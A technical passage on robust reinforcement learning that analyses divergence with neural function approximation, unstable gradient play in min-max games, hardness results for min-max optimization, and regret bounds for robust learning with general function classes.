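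Now let a single parameter move the point along a spiral that winds in the same direction and widens slowly. Learning shifts the parameter to bring the point nearer to its target. The target lies ahead and inward, but the point can only follow the spiral, so it moves ahead and slightly outward. If the spiral widens by a tenth per radian, the values nearly double with every turn and never stop growing. The data come from the system's own run, so on-policy sampling does not prevent the divergence. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy call this approximator "somewhat contrived" and leave open whether neural networks can diverge in the same way.

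### Would a very wide network behave like a linear one?

One reply to this objection is that large networks are less curved than they look. If a network has very many units in each layer, training can fit the data while hardly moving any single weight. For small changes from the initial weights θ₀, the network's output is approximately

f(s; θ₀) + ∇f(s; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each weight. The slopes at θ₀ do not change during training, so they act as fixed features, and θ − θ₀ acts as the weight list w. Learning theorists call this the neural tangent kernel or lazy-training regime.

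Several papers use this idea to recover convergence without an adversary. *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation* (2019) analyses two limits, lazy training and the mean-field regime. *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima* (2019) proves global convergence for both algorithms. *Sample Complexity and Overparameterization Bounds for Temporal Difference Learning* (2021) studies how many samples and how wide a network such a guarantee needs.

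For robust values, near-linearity does not guarantee convergence, because learning with linear features can itself diverge. The two-state example has an exact neural version. In a network of any width and depth that uses the non-linearity max(0, x) and has no constant terms, doubling the input doubles the output. If the inputs for the two states are 1 and 2, the value of state 2 is therefore always twice that of state 1. A network that fits its target at state 1 exactly then follows the update w ← γ · min(w, 2w) and diverges from any negative start.

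Constant terms would change this ratio, and so would scaling all inputs to the same length, as analyses of wide networks often do. Neither change restores a general proof, because value estimates can also diverge with linear features of equal length. For example, suppose three states a, b and c have features of length 1 that point at 0, 18 and 36 degrees in a plane, and the data come only from a and b. The value of c is then 1.9 times the value of b, minus the value of a. If a keeps the value 0 and the disturbance can push the system from b to c, each update with γ = 0.9 multiplies a negative value at b by about 1.7. How strongly the features of a particular wide network extrapolate depends on its architecture and on where the data lie.

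The wide-network papers above treat ordinary value learning, so they don't settle the robust case. In comparing the closest robust guarantees, Mandal and colleagues list one theory, by Zhou and colleagues, that extends beyond tables and linear features. It covers general function classes, but it assumes that the projected update is a contraction and that nominal transitions dominate the disturbed ones, much as Tamar and colleagues' condition requires. A proof for wide networks would need a similar limit on the disturbance, or a bound on the fitting error at states reached only under the disturbance. Mandal and colleagues also trained a neural version of their algorithm on a pendulum, but they say their theory doesn't cover that experiment.

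## Training two neural policies against each other

RARL adjusts the weights of two policy networks directly, by following the gradient of the return. The usual analysis of such methods ignores states and actions and looks only at the weights. Let x be the list of the protagonist's weights, y the list of the adversary's weights, and f(x, y) the protagonist's expected cost, which is its return with the sign reversed. Training should then solve

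min over x of ( max over y of f(x, y) ).

If f is convex in x and concave in y, and the weights lie in closed, bounded, convex sets, an equilibrium exists and gradient methods can find it. With neural networks, f is generally neither convex in x nor concave in y. There may then be no equilibrium in the weights, gradient steps may circle a solution without approaching it, and finding even an approximate local solution may take exponentially long. Solving one of these problems often leaves the others unsolved.

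### Games without an equilibrium in the weights

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives the example (x − y)², with x and y between 0 and 1. Suppose x is the protagonist network's only weight, y is the adversary network's only weight, and (x − y)² is the cost, which the protagonist minimizes and the adversary maximizes. No pair (x, y) is an equilibrium, because the adversary can raise the cost whenever x = y and the protagonist can lower it whenever they differ. If the protagonist chooses first, its best choice is x = ½, which limits the cost to ¼, so the min-max is ¼. If the adversary chooses first, the protagonist matches it and the cost is 0, so the max-min is 0.

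There may be no equilibrium even if each player considers only small changes to its weights. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives the example of the cost sin(x + y), where one player chooses x to minimize the cost and the other chooses y to maximize it. Because the cost depends only on x + y, any point where both slopes are zero is either a minimum in both x and y or a maximum in both. The maximizing player can gain by moving away from a minimum, and the minimizing player can gain by moving away from a maximum.

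Gradient training can still settle in such games, but possibly at a poor point. For the cost (x − y)², both slopes are zero whenever x = y. Two networks that reach x = y = 0.2 stop updating at a cost of 0, although the adversary could raise the cost to 0.64 by switching to y = 1.

Jin and colleagues respond by changing the definition of a solution. An engineer chooses a controller first, and the errors of the real machine act on it afterwards. The min-max problem has the same order of moves, so the two players need not be in equilibrium. A global minimax point is an x with the lowest worst-case cost, together with a worst y for it. Such a point exists if f is continuous and the weights lie in closed, bounded sets. The local version requires that y is a local maximum for the given x, and that no small change in x lowers the cost once the adversary has made a small change in response.

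Their example is f = −x² + 5xy − y² at the point (0, 0). If y stays at 0, the protagonist can lower the cost to −0.01 by moving to x = 0.1, so the point is not an equilibrium. But the adversary can then raise the cost to 0.0525 by moving to y = 0.25. If the adversary always responds optimally to x, the cost is 5.25x², so the protagonist's best choice is x = 0.

Local minimax points need not exist either. Let x be a vehicle's steering offset, y a side wind, and the cost

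f(x, y) = xy − (y² − 1)².

The worst winds at x = 0 are y = 1 and y = −1, which both give a cost of 0. Any other offset has a worst-case cost of at least |x|, so x = 0 is the most robust choice. Suppose the adversary follows its gradient quickly and the protagonist follows its own slowly. While the wind is near y = 1, the protagonist keeps lowering x. At x ≈ −1.54 the adversary's local maximum on that side disappears, and the wind swings to y ≈ −1.15. The protagonist then raises x until the wind swings back at x ≈ 1.54, and the cycle repeats. Just before each swing, the measured cost is −1.33, but the worst-case cost is 1.67.

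The vehicle keeps oscillating because its adversary searches only locally. If the adversary always found the worst wind on either side, x would stay within about one step of zero. Jin and colleagues give an efficiency guarantee that assumes the adversary's problem is solved, at least approximately, for every x. For neural adversaries, that assumption already includes most of what one would like to prove.

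### Distributions over networks

Another way to recover an equilibrium is to let each player choose a probability distribution over weights and draw a network from it before each episode. The average cost is linear in each player's distribution, so the classical equality of min-max and max-min holds again if f is continuous and the weights lie in closed, bounded sets. For the cost (x − y)², the adversary picks 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip and the protagonist always plays ½. The expected cost is ¼, and neither player can improve on it by changing only their own strategy.

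*Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban et al., 2020) applies this to action-robust training. Langevin dynamics adds Gaussian noise to every gradient step, so the weights keep moving and are in good regions more often than bad ones. The weights reached along the way serve as approximate samples from the desired distribution.

The theorems compare methods on a stylized game with two variables. In this game, ordinary gradient play either reaches the equilibrium or gets stuck at a stationary point that isn't an equilibrium, while the sampling method escapes such points in expectation. The deep version of the sampling method, which uses networks on simulated robots, was generally more robust than the earlier method tested against it, but the theorems do not cover it. One conference reviewer called the objectives in the theorems "too stylized"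 for general reinforcement learning. Linearity helps only in the space of distributions, which is much larger than the space of weights. A few noisy runs may poorly represent a distribution over thousands of weights.

### Updates that circle

Even a game with an obvious equilibrium can defeat gradient steps. Take the cost xy, with the equilibrium at (0, 0). With step size 0.1, simultaneous updates are

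x ← x − 0.1y and y ← y + 0.1x.

Each update multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + 0.1² = 1.01. After 1,000 steps, the players are 1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145 times as far from it as at the start.

Taking turns, as RARL does, can prevent the steady growth, but the players still circle. If each player takes ten steps per turn, the pair returns exactly to its starting point every six rounds. With 25 steps per turn, the distance eventually grows fourfold per round. Whether the players circle or diverge therefore depends on the number of steps per turn, a tunable setting in RARL.

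In ordinary minimization, a small enough gradient step lowers the cost, so the path can never return to an earlier point. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that when two players push the same cost in opposite directions, the path can loop even though each player keeps improving. The current cost then doesn't show whether training is making progress.

Several modifications stop the players from circling when the cost is xy. The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and applies them at the original point. With the same step size, it brings the players about 145 times closer to the equilibrium in 1,000 steps. Averaging all the iterates can also work, but it requires the cost to be convex in one player's variables and concave in the other's. For neural policies, averaging the weights of two good networks may produce a bad one, just as the average of two stabilizing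 matrices could fail to stabilize the system.

### A faster adversary

Giving the adversary larger steps helps in a different way, by keeping y close to a best response while x changes. If both players use step size 0.01 on Jin and colleagues' example, −x² + 5xy − y², they spiral outward, and their distance from (0, 0) grows by about 0.1 per cent per step. Raising only the adversary's step size to 0.1 makes that distance shrink by about 8 per cent per step.

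This is a case of a general result in the same paper. As the adversary's steps become very large relative to the protagonist's, the points where gradient play can settle stably are exactly the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. The result applies to any sufficiently smooth f, which includes the cost of many neural policies if the gradients are exact. However, it only shows where training can settle, not that it will. The vehicle in the side wind has no such point, so its training never settles, however fast the adversary learns.

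*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) proves convergence for Markov games with finitely many states and actions. Each player stores its action probabilities in a table and mixes in some random exploration. Each player sees the state, its own actions and its own rewards, but not the other player's actions. The game has some chance of ending after every round. To reach accuracy ε, the slow player uses a learning rate of order ε^10.5 and the fast player uses one of order ε^6. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the fast player's learning rate is about 32,000 times larger.

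A bounded version of xy shows why the gap in speed matters and why the guarantee covers only the slow player. If y is limited to between −1 and 1, like a force with a maximum strength, the worst-case cost of x is |x|. When both players take equally small steps, x and y end up swinging between about −1 and 1. When the adversary's steps are 10,000 times larger, y still swings across its whole range, but x moves only about 0.01 to either side of zero, so it stays nearly optimal even though the pair never settles.

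In the theorem, the slow player's worst-case return, averaged over all its policies during training, comes within ε of the best possible. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in 1/ε, the size of the game, and a coefficient that measures how hard some states are to reach. An engineer would therefore make the protagonist the slow player and pick one of its past policies at random, because the theorem gives no guarantee for the last policy alone.

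The costs in these games are not convex in x or concave in y, even when the policies are tables. The proof uses a weaker property called gradient dominance, which means that against a fixed opponent, a player whose gradient is nearly zero is close to a best response. Following the gradient therefore can't end in a bad local optimum. Neural policies can have zero gradients far from a best response, as the two-layer linear controller discussed earlier does, so the theorem does not cover them. Daskalakis and colleagues expect that extending extragradient and similar methods from matrix games to Markov games will need new proof techniques.

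### Anticipating the response

Instead of waiting for a fast adversary to respond, the protagonist can calculate how it would respond. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, use this idea for neural policies. In a Stackelberg game one player commits first and the other responds. With subscripts for derivatives, the protagonist's total gradient is

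fₓ − fₓᵧ (fᵧᵧ)⁻¹ fᵧ.

The second term estimates how the adversary's response changes with x and how that change affects the cost. For −x² + 5xy − y², the total gradient is 10.5x, which does not depend on y. So with a step size of 0.01, x shrinks by 10.5 per cent per step, regardless of how fast the adversary updates.

The correction term is zero when fᵧ = 0, so if the adversary has reached a best response, the total gradient equals the ordinary one. The correction matters when the adversary has not reached a best response, or when its objective is not the exact opposite of the protagonist's, as in Huang and colleagues' game. They found that an adversary trained only to lower the protagonist's return often creates tasks that no policy can solve, so they also reward it for keeping the task solvable by a separately trained expert. When the two objectives have equal weight, the adversary maximizes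 regret, the gap between the expert's return and the protagonist's.

The convergence guarantee, taken from earlier work by Fiez and colleagues, is local. If the updates start near a suitable solution and regularity conditions hold, they converge to a point that satisfies the first- and second-order conditions for a leader's best choice. With the mixed objective, that choice need not have the best worst-case return.

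Those regularity conditions often fail for networks. In a network with units of the form max(0, x), doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it does not change the output. At a best response the cost is therefore flat in that direction, so the matrix fᵧᵧ has no inverse. Huang and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix before inverting, which makes the calculation possible but changes the gradient. The matrix also has about 32 million entries for a network with 5,700 weights. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on robot control and highway merging, training was more stable than with earlier methods, but the theorem does not explain that result for networks of this kind.

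### Penalties and the idealized game of ADV-0

Adding a penalty to each player's objective can also stop the circling, but it can shift the solution. The cost xy + 0.05x² − 0.05y² penalizes both players for moving away from zero, and 1,000 simultaneous steps with step size 0.1 bring them about 145 times closer to it. The same penalties move the equilibrium of the cost (x − 1)y from x = 1 to x ≈ 0.99.

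In Markov games, a common penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) uses it in ADV-0, a method that trains a driving policy against a generator of trajectories for the surrounding traffic. Training rewards the generator for lowering the driving policy's return and penalizes it, with strength τ, for departing from a model of ordinary traffic.

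The best response to a fixed driver has an explicit form. It multiplies the ordinary probability of each traffic trajectory Y by exp(−J/τ), where J is the driver's return against Y, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The worst case in the Bellman update becomes a soft minimum,

−τ log E[ exp(−q/τ) ],

where q is the driver's value under each trajectory and the average runs over ordinary traffic. If q is 0 or 10 with equal probability, the soft minimum is 0.69 for τ = 1 and 3.80 for τ = 10, compared with a true minimum of 0 and an average of 5. If every q changes by at most c, the soft minimum also changes by at most c. The contraction argument for tables therefore applies, and repeated updates converge to a unique value.

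The theorem assumes exact inner optimization and exact policy improvement, and the paper calls the updates idealized. The neural algorithm differs from them in several ways:

- It samples a limited number of trajectories from the generator instead of considering all of them.
- It estimates the driver's return against each one from the geometry of recent drives, without running the simulator.
- It trains the generator on pairs of trajectories, raising the probability of the one with the lower estimated return.
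- It improves the driver by ordinary reinforcement learning steps on a network's weights.

In a test with 12,800 simulated drives, attacks chosen by the estimate left the driver with an average return of 29.9. Choosing from the same candidate trajectories by their simulated returns lowered the average to 27.6. The inner minimization is therefore inexact even among the sampled trajectories, and the test does not measure how much further an unsampled trajectory could lower the return.

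The game in the theorem also differs from the game in the simulator. The Bellman update lets the attacker choose a new distribution at every state, whereas the generator produces a whole traffic trajectory for a scene. The update also lets the attacker respond to each of the driver's actions. The contraction implies that this game has a unique value, but the Nash equilibrium claimed in the theorem also requires the value to be the same whichever player moves first. The order can change the value, as in the finite games above, so the contraction alone cannot establish the equilibrium.

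A second theorem bounds the driver's return in real traffic from below by its return in training minus

(√2 γVₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)) · √D,

where Vₘₐₓ is the largest possible value and D the average divergence of the generator from the traffic model. With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, the subtracted term is 14 times the largest possible value, so the bound says nothing useful. It contains no separate term for the difference between real traffic and the model.

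The evidence for ADV-0 is therefore experimental. Averaged over six learning algorithms and five kinds of test traffic, drivers trained with the full method crashed in 24 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for drivers trained on recorded traffic. The method worked best with τ = 0.1. Values close to zero bring the game closer to the true worst case, but they gave worse results. The paper suggests that an overly aggressive attacker overwhelms the driver early in training.

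### What the hardness results rule out

In minimization, gradient descent finds an approximate stationary point of a smooth function in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the required accuracy. Complexity theory indicates that no method can do the same for every min-max problem with a smooth cost.

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis consider a modest target called an (ε, δ)-local solution, a pair from which neither player can gain ε or more by moving a distance of at most δ. Such a pair always exists if δ is small enough relative to ε and the smoothness of f. For the cost (x − y)², with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, every pair with x = y qualifies, because neither player can gain more than 0.0025 by moving at most 0.05. A pair can therefore be a local solution even if its protagonist is far from robust.

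They prove that finding such a pair is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient method for finding one. The standard example is an enormous graph made of directed paths and loops, in which one is given the start of one path and must find another endpoint. Following the path works, but it can take exponentially many steps. Computing Nash equilibria of general two-player games is in the same class, so an efficient method for finding local min-max solutions would also make it possible to compute these equilibria efficiently, which is a long-standing open problem.

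Their proof requires joint constraints, which make the values of y that the adversary may choose depend on the protagonist's x. RARL has no such constraints, because each network's weights can vary regardless of the other's. This difference matters because their lower bound applies even when the cost is concave in y, a case that is tractable with independent constraints. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) found that when the two players have different constraints of this coupled kind, the problem is hard even for costs as simple as xy, which are linear in each player's variables.

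The proofs use the joint constraint to keep the two players' choices, x and y, nearly equal. They start from a map F whose fixed points are hard to find and build a cost function from F(x) · (x − y). When x and y are nearly equal, the slopes of this function in x and y are close to F(x) and −F(x), and a solution of the game gives a solution for F. Without the constraint, the proofs can't rely on x and y staying close, because if one player gains by imitating the other, the other gains by moving away.

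Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, overcame this obstacle and proved PPAD-hardness when every weight varies independently between 0 and 1. They represent each bit of a logical circuit by the distance between parts of x and y, with 0 for close and 1 for far apart. At a solution of the game, either every gate of the circuit works, which solves one hard problem, or some pair stays close when it should be far apart, which gives a solution to another.

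Three further results from 2026 close off most of the obvious ways to avoid hardness:

- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, prove that any method that learns about f only by evaluating it and its gradient needs exponentially many evaluations in the worst case. This holds even if PPAD problems turn out to be easy.
- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, prove PPAD-hardness for quadratic costs in which each variable appears in at most three terms.
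- Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, show that one variable per player is enough to rule out methods whose running time grows polynomially with the number of correct digits, unless a class of problems called CLS is easy.

The lower bound on evaluations that corresponds to the last result grows like 1/√ε. For an accuracy of one in a million, that is on the order of 1,000 evaluations, which a computer can handle easily. The serious obstacle is having many variables, as a neural network does. But "exponential" here means 2 raised to some fixed power of the dimension, possibly a small one, so the theorem gives no specific number of evaluations for a network with 5,700 weights.

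### Do these results apply to robots?

A hardness theorem shows that every efficient method fails on some costs, but those costs may never arise in practice. The costs in these proofs encode logical circuits, and nobody has shown that balancing a pendulum or walking produces similar ones. The quadratic result also relies on limiting the variables to between 0 and 1. Without limits, the stationary points of a quadratic cost can be found easily by solving a system of linear equations. Network weights usually have no hard limits, although motors and disturbance forces do.

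Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggest that hardness is a fundamental reason adversarial training so often fails in practice. But gradient steps also fail on easy problems such as xy and the linear-quadratic game, so unstable training is not evidence that a task is hard.

The theorems imply that smoothness of the cost alone can't guarantee efficient convergence, even to an approximate stationary point, so a proof for neural policies must use some specific property of the game or the networks. Finite Markov games and linear-quadratic games have such properties, since both have efficient algorithms even though neither is convex in x and concave in y.

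Restricting the adversary can give the problem helpful structure. Suppose an engineer lists 50 disturbance policies, and the adversary only chooses the probability of drawing each one at the start of an episode. The expected cost is then linear in those probabilities, and therefore concave. Bernasconi and colleagues note that gradient methods then find local solutions with a polynomial number of evaluations, even if the protagonist is a neural network with a smooth cost. But the solution is only local for the protagonist, and it protects at best against the 50 listed disturbances.

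Another way is to extend gradient dominance from tables to networks. Suppose a network outputs the action probabilities for every state of a finite game, and let M be the matrix of derivatives of these probabilities with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, the weight gradient is Mᵀ times the table gradient. If there is a σ > 0 such that |Mᵀv| ≥ σ|v| for every table gradient v, a small weight gradient implies a small table gradient. A player whose weights have stopped changing is then close to a best response, as with a table.

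This condition requires at least as many weights as there are free entries in the table, and σ must stay above zero throughout training. The walker's network has far fewer weights than a table of its states would have entries, so it cannot change its action in each state independently. Its gradient can therefore vanish while the table's gradient still points toward a better policy. A proof for networks of practical size needs an assumption about which policies or values matter in the game and how well the network can represent them.

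## Learning theory for rich function classes

Learning theorists have proved bounds on how many simulated steps are enough to find a policy whose worst-case return is close to the best possible. These bounds apply to function approximators that need not be linear. Instead of linearity, the proofs rely on assumptions about the function class, which is the set of all value functions that an approximator can express. For a neural network, this set contains every function that some choice of weights produces.

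### Closure under the robust update

Let Q(s, a) be an estimate of the worst-case return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The robust Bellman operator replaces it by

(RQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of E[ max over b of Q(s′, b) ].

Some of the theory concerns fixed-length episodes, where γ = 1 and each step has its own Q. A function class is Bellman complete if R maps every function in the class to a function in the class.

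A function class can contain the true values and still be incomplete, because an update can produce values outside the class. In the two-state example with features 1 and 2, the weight w = 0 gives the true values. But if the disturbance can move the system to state 2 from either state, one update turns the values −1 and −2 into −1.8 in both states, which no single weight can produce. With a complete class, a fit to enough data can match every update, so the fitting error E in Mandal and colleagues' bound is zero.

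Using a larger network doesn't necessarily bring the function class closer to completeness. The class that contains only the optimal Q is complete, because R leaves that function unchanged. If any other function is added, the class stays complete only if it also contains that function's update under R, the update of that update, and so on. Theorists therefore often assume approximate completeness, which allows a small average error over the data.

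### Estimating the worst case from nominal data

The minimum in R runs over transition probabilities that the learner never observes. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022) rewrite this minimum so that it can be estimated from nominal data alone. Their adversary may move up to a fraction ρ of the probability in each next-state distribution to other states (a total variation distance of at most ρ). They also assume a fail state, such as a fallen pole, that earns no reward and that the system cannot leave. Its value is zero, the lowest possible when rewards are non-negative.

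If v(s′) is the value of the next state, the worst expected next value then equals

max over η of ( E[ min(v(s′), η) ] − ρη ),

where the expectation uses only nominal transitions. Suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, and ρ = 0.2. The adversary moves 0.2 of the probability from the good state to the fail state, so the expected value falls from 9.2 to 0.7 · 10 + 0.1 · 2 = 7.2. The formula gives the same answer at η = 10, where it equals 9.2 − 2.

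The best η differs between state-action pairs, so the algorithm learns it as a second function, g(s, a). It chooses g to maximize the average of min(v(s′), g(s, a)) − ρg(s, a) over the data. If g can take any value at each pair, the g with the best average is also the best at every pair in the data. The resulting method, Robust Fitted Q-Iteration, fits g for the current Q, uses g to compute a robust target for each recorded transition, fits a new Q to the targets, and repeats.

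The learner has only a fixed dataset of transitions from the nominal system, so it can't explore states missing from the data. Panaganti and colleagues therefore assume coverage, meaning that any policy run in the nominal system would visit each state-action pair at most a constant factor more often than the pair occurs in the data. They prove that the method finds a near-optimal robust policy given coverage, approximate completeness and a suitable function class for g.

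### Optimistic exploration

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, replace the fixed dataset with exploration. Their learner runs K episodes of H steps in the nominal system. Each candidate f consists of one value function per step, and each episode proceeds as follows:

1. For every candidate, fit g to all data collected so far and compute the robust targets.
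2. Keep a candidate if its squared error against its own targets is within a set tolerance of the smallest error that any function in the class achieves on them. The candidates that remain form the confidence set.
3. From this set, choose the candidate that predicts the highest value at the start.
4. Run the policy that takes the best action according to this candidate, and add the new transitions to the data.

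After the last episode, the algorithm returns one of the K policies at random.

The choice in step 3 makes the learner try policies that might be good. With high probability, the confidence set contains the optimal function, so the chosen candidate predicts a return at least as high as the best possible worst-case return. If its policy does worse than predicted, the candidate must be inconsistent with its own robust update somewhere along the policy's path, and data from there eventually eliminate it.

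The difference f − Rf at each step is called the robust Bellman residual. It is zero everywhere for the optimal function. The robust Bellman-Eluder dimension, d, is the length of the longest sequence of policies in which every policy is informative given the earlier ones. A new policy is informative if some candidate function's residual averages close to zero over the states and actions visited by each earlier policy, but not over those visited by the new policy.

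In a table with S states and A actions, a residual can be large at one pair and zero at all others, so the dimension can be as large as S · A. If k numbers determine every average residual linearly, about k well-chosen policies are enough to detect all errors. Ghosh and colleagues obtain a dimension of S · A for tables and k for linear transition models, up to logarithmic factors.

They don't bound the dimension for neural networks, and it can be enormous. A network with two hidden layers can produce a narrow bump around any chosen state. For the 17 variables of the two-legged walker, this takes only 34 units in the first layer and one in the second. With ten values per variable, there are 10¹⁷ states, and the network can produce a bump at any one of them that is zero at all the others. If the residuals can take this form and different policies can reach each state separately, the dimension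 is at least 10¹⁷, which is as large as the table the network is meant to replace.

### The regret bound

Regret is the sum, over all K episodes, of the gap between the best possible worst-case return and the worst-case return of the policy used. Ghosh and colleagues bound it, up to logarithmic factors, by

H · B · √(dK) + ε′.

B bounds the terms in the rewritten worst case, and ε′ measures how well the class for g can represent the best η. The first term grows more slowly than K, so its contribution to the average regret per episode goes to zero. The theorem assumes completeness, bounded terms, a small ε′ for every policy's data, and an adversary that can create only transitions that are possible in the nominal system.

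For total variation sets with ε′ = 0, a worst-case return within ε of the best requires on the order of

H⁵ · min(H, 1/ρ)² · d · log(|F| · |G|) / ε²

steps, where |F| and |G| are the numbers of functions in the two classes. The bound has no separate factor for the number of states. Infinite classes require a finite approximation, and its size takes the place of |F| or |G|.

Their own experiment on a pole balanced on a cart shows how large this number is. It used 500-step episodes, a radius of 0.5 for two of the three tests, and two networks, one for values and one for g, with 17,410 weights each. Storing each weight in 32 bits makes the logarithm about 770,000. For an error of 50 out of a possible 500, the formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁶ · d steps, before constant factors. The training run had at most 250,000 steps, so the bound can't explain its outcome.

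The corresponding rate for Kullback-Leibler sets can't hold when the radius is small. It is proportional to the square of the radius, so it falls to zero as the set shrinks, but a set of radius zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning, which also needs data.

### Nominal runs and worst-case runs

The published proof also has a gap for some uncertainty sets. It bounds a policy's regret by the sum of its candidate's residuals along runs under the worst-case transitions, then replaces these runs with runs under the nominal transitions without stating a condition that would justify the change.

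A two-step example shows that a candidate value function can have a small average residual in nominal runs and still produce a policy with much larger worst-case regret. The first step leads to state A with probability 0.99 and to state B with probability 0.01, but an adversary with a Kullback-Leibler radius of about 1.6 can raise the probability of B to ½. State A gives a reward of 1. In state B, a good action gives ½ and a bad action gives 0, but the candidate wrongly predicts 1 for the bad action. The candidate is optimistic, because it predicts a return of 1 at the start and the best worst-case return is 0.75. Its policy takes the bad action in B and has a worst-case return of 0.5, so the regret is 0.25. Its average residual in nominal runs is only 0.01, because they seldom reach B.

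With total variation sets and a fail state, the replacement is harmless. The worst case moves probability from ordinary states to the fail state, so no ordinary state becomes more likely than in nominal runs. For Kullback-Leibler and chi-square sets, the proof needs a limit on how much more often a state occurs in the worst case than in the data.

The proof has a similar problem with ε′. It divides ε′ by the total number of steps, but the lemma it cites does not. Without the division, the error recurs at every step and contributes up to K · H · ε′ to the regret. The average regret per episode then stays near H · ε′ however long the learner trains, unless the class for g represents the best η exactly.

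### Extensions to games

*Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Zhou and Wei, 2026) adds an opponent to the uncertain transitions, so the protagonist must withstand both the opponent's actions and the worst transition probabilities. The algorithm keeps the confidence set and the optimistic choice, but solves a small matrix game at each state to find the two policies. In a fraction p of the episodes, one player instead plays its best response according to the current estimates. These episodes provide data on states that the chosen pair of policies would not reach.

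They explicitly state the missing condition, that the worst-case runs may visit a state or action at most a fixed factor more often than the collected data do. Their bound also contains the term H · K · ε′, without the division. They call their theorems for general function classes conditional, because the theorems assume that the confidence set works and that the learner estimates the robust update accurately enough. Both assumptions still have to be proved for each particular class.

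Their most complete scalable result assumes that the nominal transitions are linear mixtures. When the necessary coverage comes only from the best-response episodes, the regret over K episodes grows like K^(2/3) instead of √K. Ignoring constants, the average regret per episode after a million episodes is 0.01 instead of 0.001.

Zhou and Wei point out that a small regret does not certify a Nash equilibrium. Their regret compares the value of the game with the return when the chosen protagonist and opponent play each other, so a weak opponent can make it small or negative. In the averaging game discussed earlier, a pair could achieve exactly the value of the game even though its protagonist was not robust. Certifying an equilibrium would require a bound on the pair's exploitability. In Zhou and Wei's main experiment, one setting of the algorithm raised the return by 0.0094 over the non-robust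 version's 0.230. For a second setting, the confidence interval for the improvement included zero.

*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) studies several players whose interests need not conflict. Its regret bound replaces the Bellman-Eluder dimension with a decoupling coefficient, which measures how well small errors on nominal data predict small errors in worst-case values when the players influence one another. The bound has no explicit factor for the number of joint actions, which is 100,000 for five players with ten actions each.

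The multi-player model differs from disturbance-based training because each player has its own uncertainty set and plans for the transitions that are worst for itself. An adversary would therefore also guard against transitions that hurt it, so its policy may not be the most damaging one for the protagonist. Zhou and Wei avoid this by giving both players one shared payoff, with the opponent's policy and the transitions both chosen to lower it.

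### The optimization behind the bounds

These bounds give the amount of data needed, assuming that the learner can find the required functions. In step 3 of the optimistic algorithm, the learner must find the candidate in the confidence set with the highest predicted start value, and deciding whether a candidate belongs to that set requires fitting g for it. With 17,410 weights per network, the learner cannot check the candidates one by one. The set of acceptable weights is generally not convex, so a gradient method may stop at a candidate that is only locally best.

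If the search misses the best candidate, the learner may stop exploring. Suppose the learner knows that one action earns 0.5 and has not tried another that earns 1. The confidence set contains functions that predict 1 for the untried action, but gradient steps find only functions that predict at most 0.4. The learner then never tries that action and loses 0.5 in every episode, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes K, even though the function class is complete. More computing time would not necessarily help, because general min-max problems are computationally hard.

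The calculations are easier for linear classes. Zhou and Wei reduce fitting g to ridge regression, which has a closed-form solution, and choosing policies to solving small matrix games. No comparable reduction is known for general neural networks.

Ghosh and colleagues' neural version has no confidence set. It explores by choosing random actions some of the time and takes one gradient step on each network per simulated step. According to the published pseudocode, it also treats g differently. The theorem chooses g to minimize the average of

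(g − v(s′))₊ − (1 − ρ)g,

and uses the negative of that minimum as the worst-case next value. The pseudocode instead trains g to bring this expression close to zero and then adds it to the ordinary next value. If the expression reaches zero, the update is the ordinary, non-robust one.

The neural version nevertheless did well in experiments. When the simulator replaced about 30 per cent of the agent's actions with random ones, its return was nearly twice that of a standard deep Q-network. With pole lengths between 25 and 200 per cent of the original, its return stayed near the maximum of 500, while that of the best non-robust method ranged from about 330 to 480. These results don't test the regret bound, which applies to a different algorithm.

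### Why these sets leave out forces

Ghosh and colleagues explain in the multi-player paper why the adversary must not be able to create new transitions. A learner in the nominal system cannot observe states that this system never reaches, and without the assumption its regret can grow exponentially. But the assumption also excludes pushes in a deterministic simulator, for the same reason as Tamar and colleagues' condition does. The papers don't state this exclusion; it is an inference from the theorems' definitions.

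Adding noise to the simulator makes every shift possible in principle, but the divergence can still be huge. Suppose the next position has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a push shifts its mean by 0.05. The original and shifted distributions then differ as follows:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.988 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 12.5 |
| Chi-square divergence | about 7 × 10¹⁰ |
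| Wasserstein distance | 0.05 |

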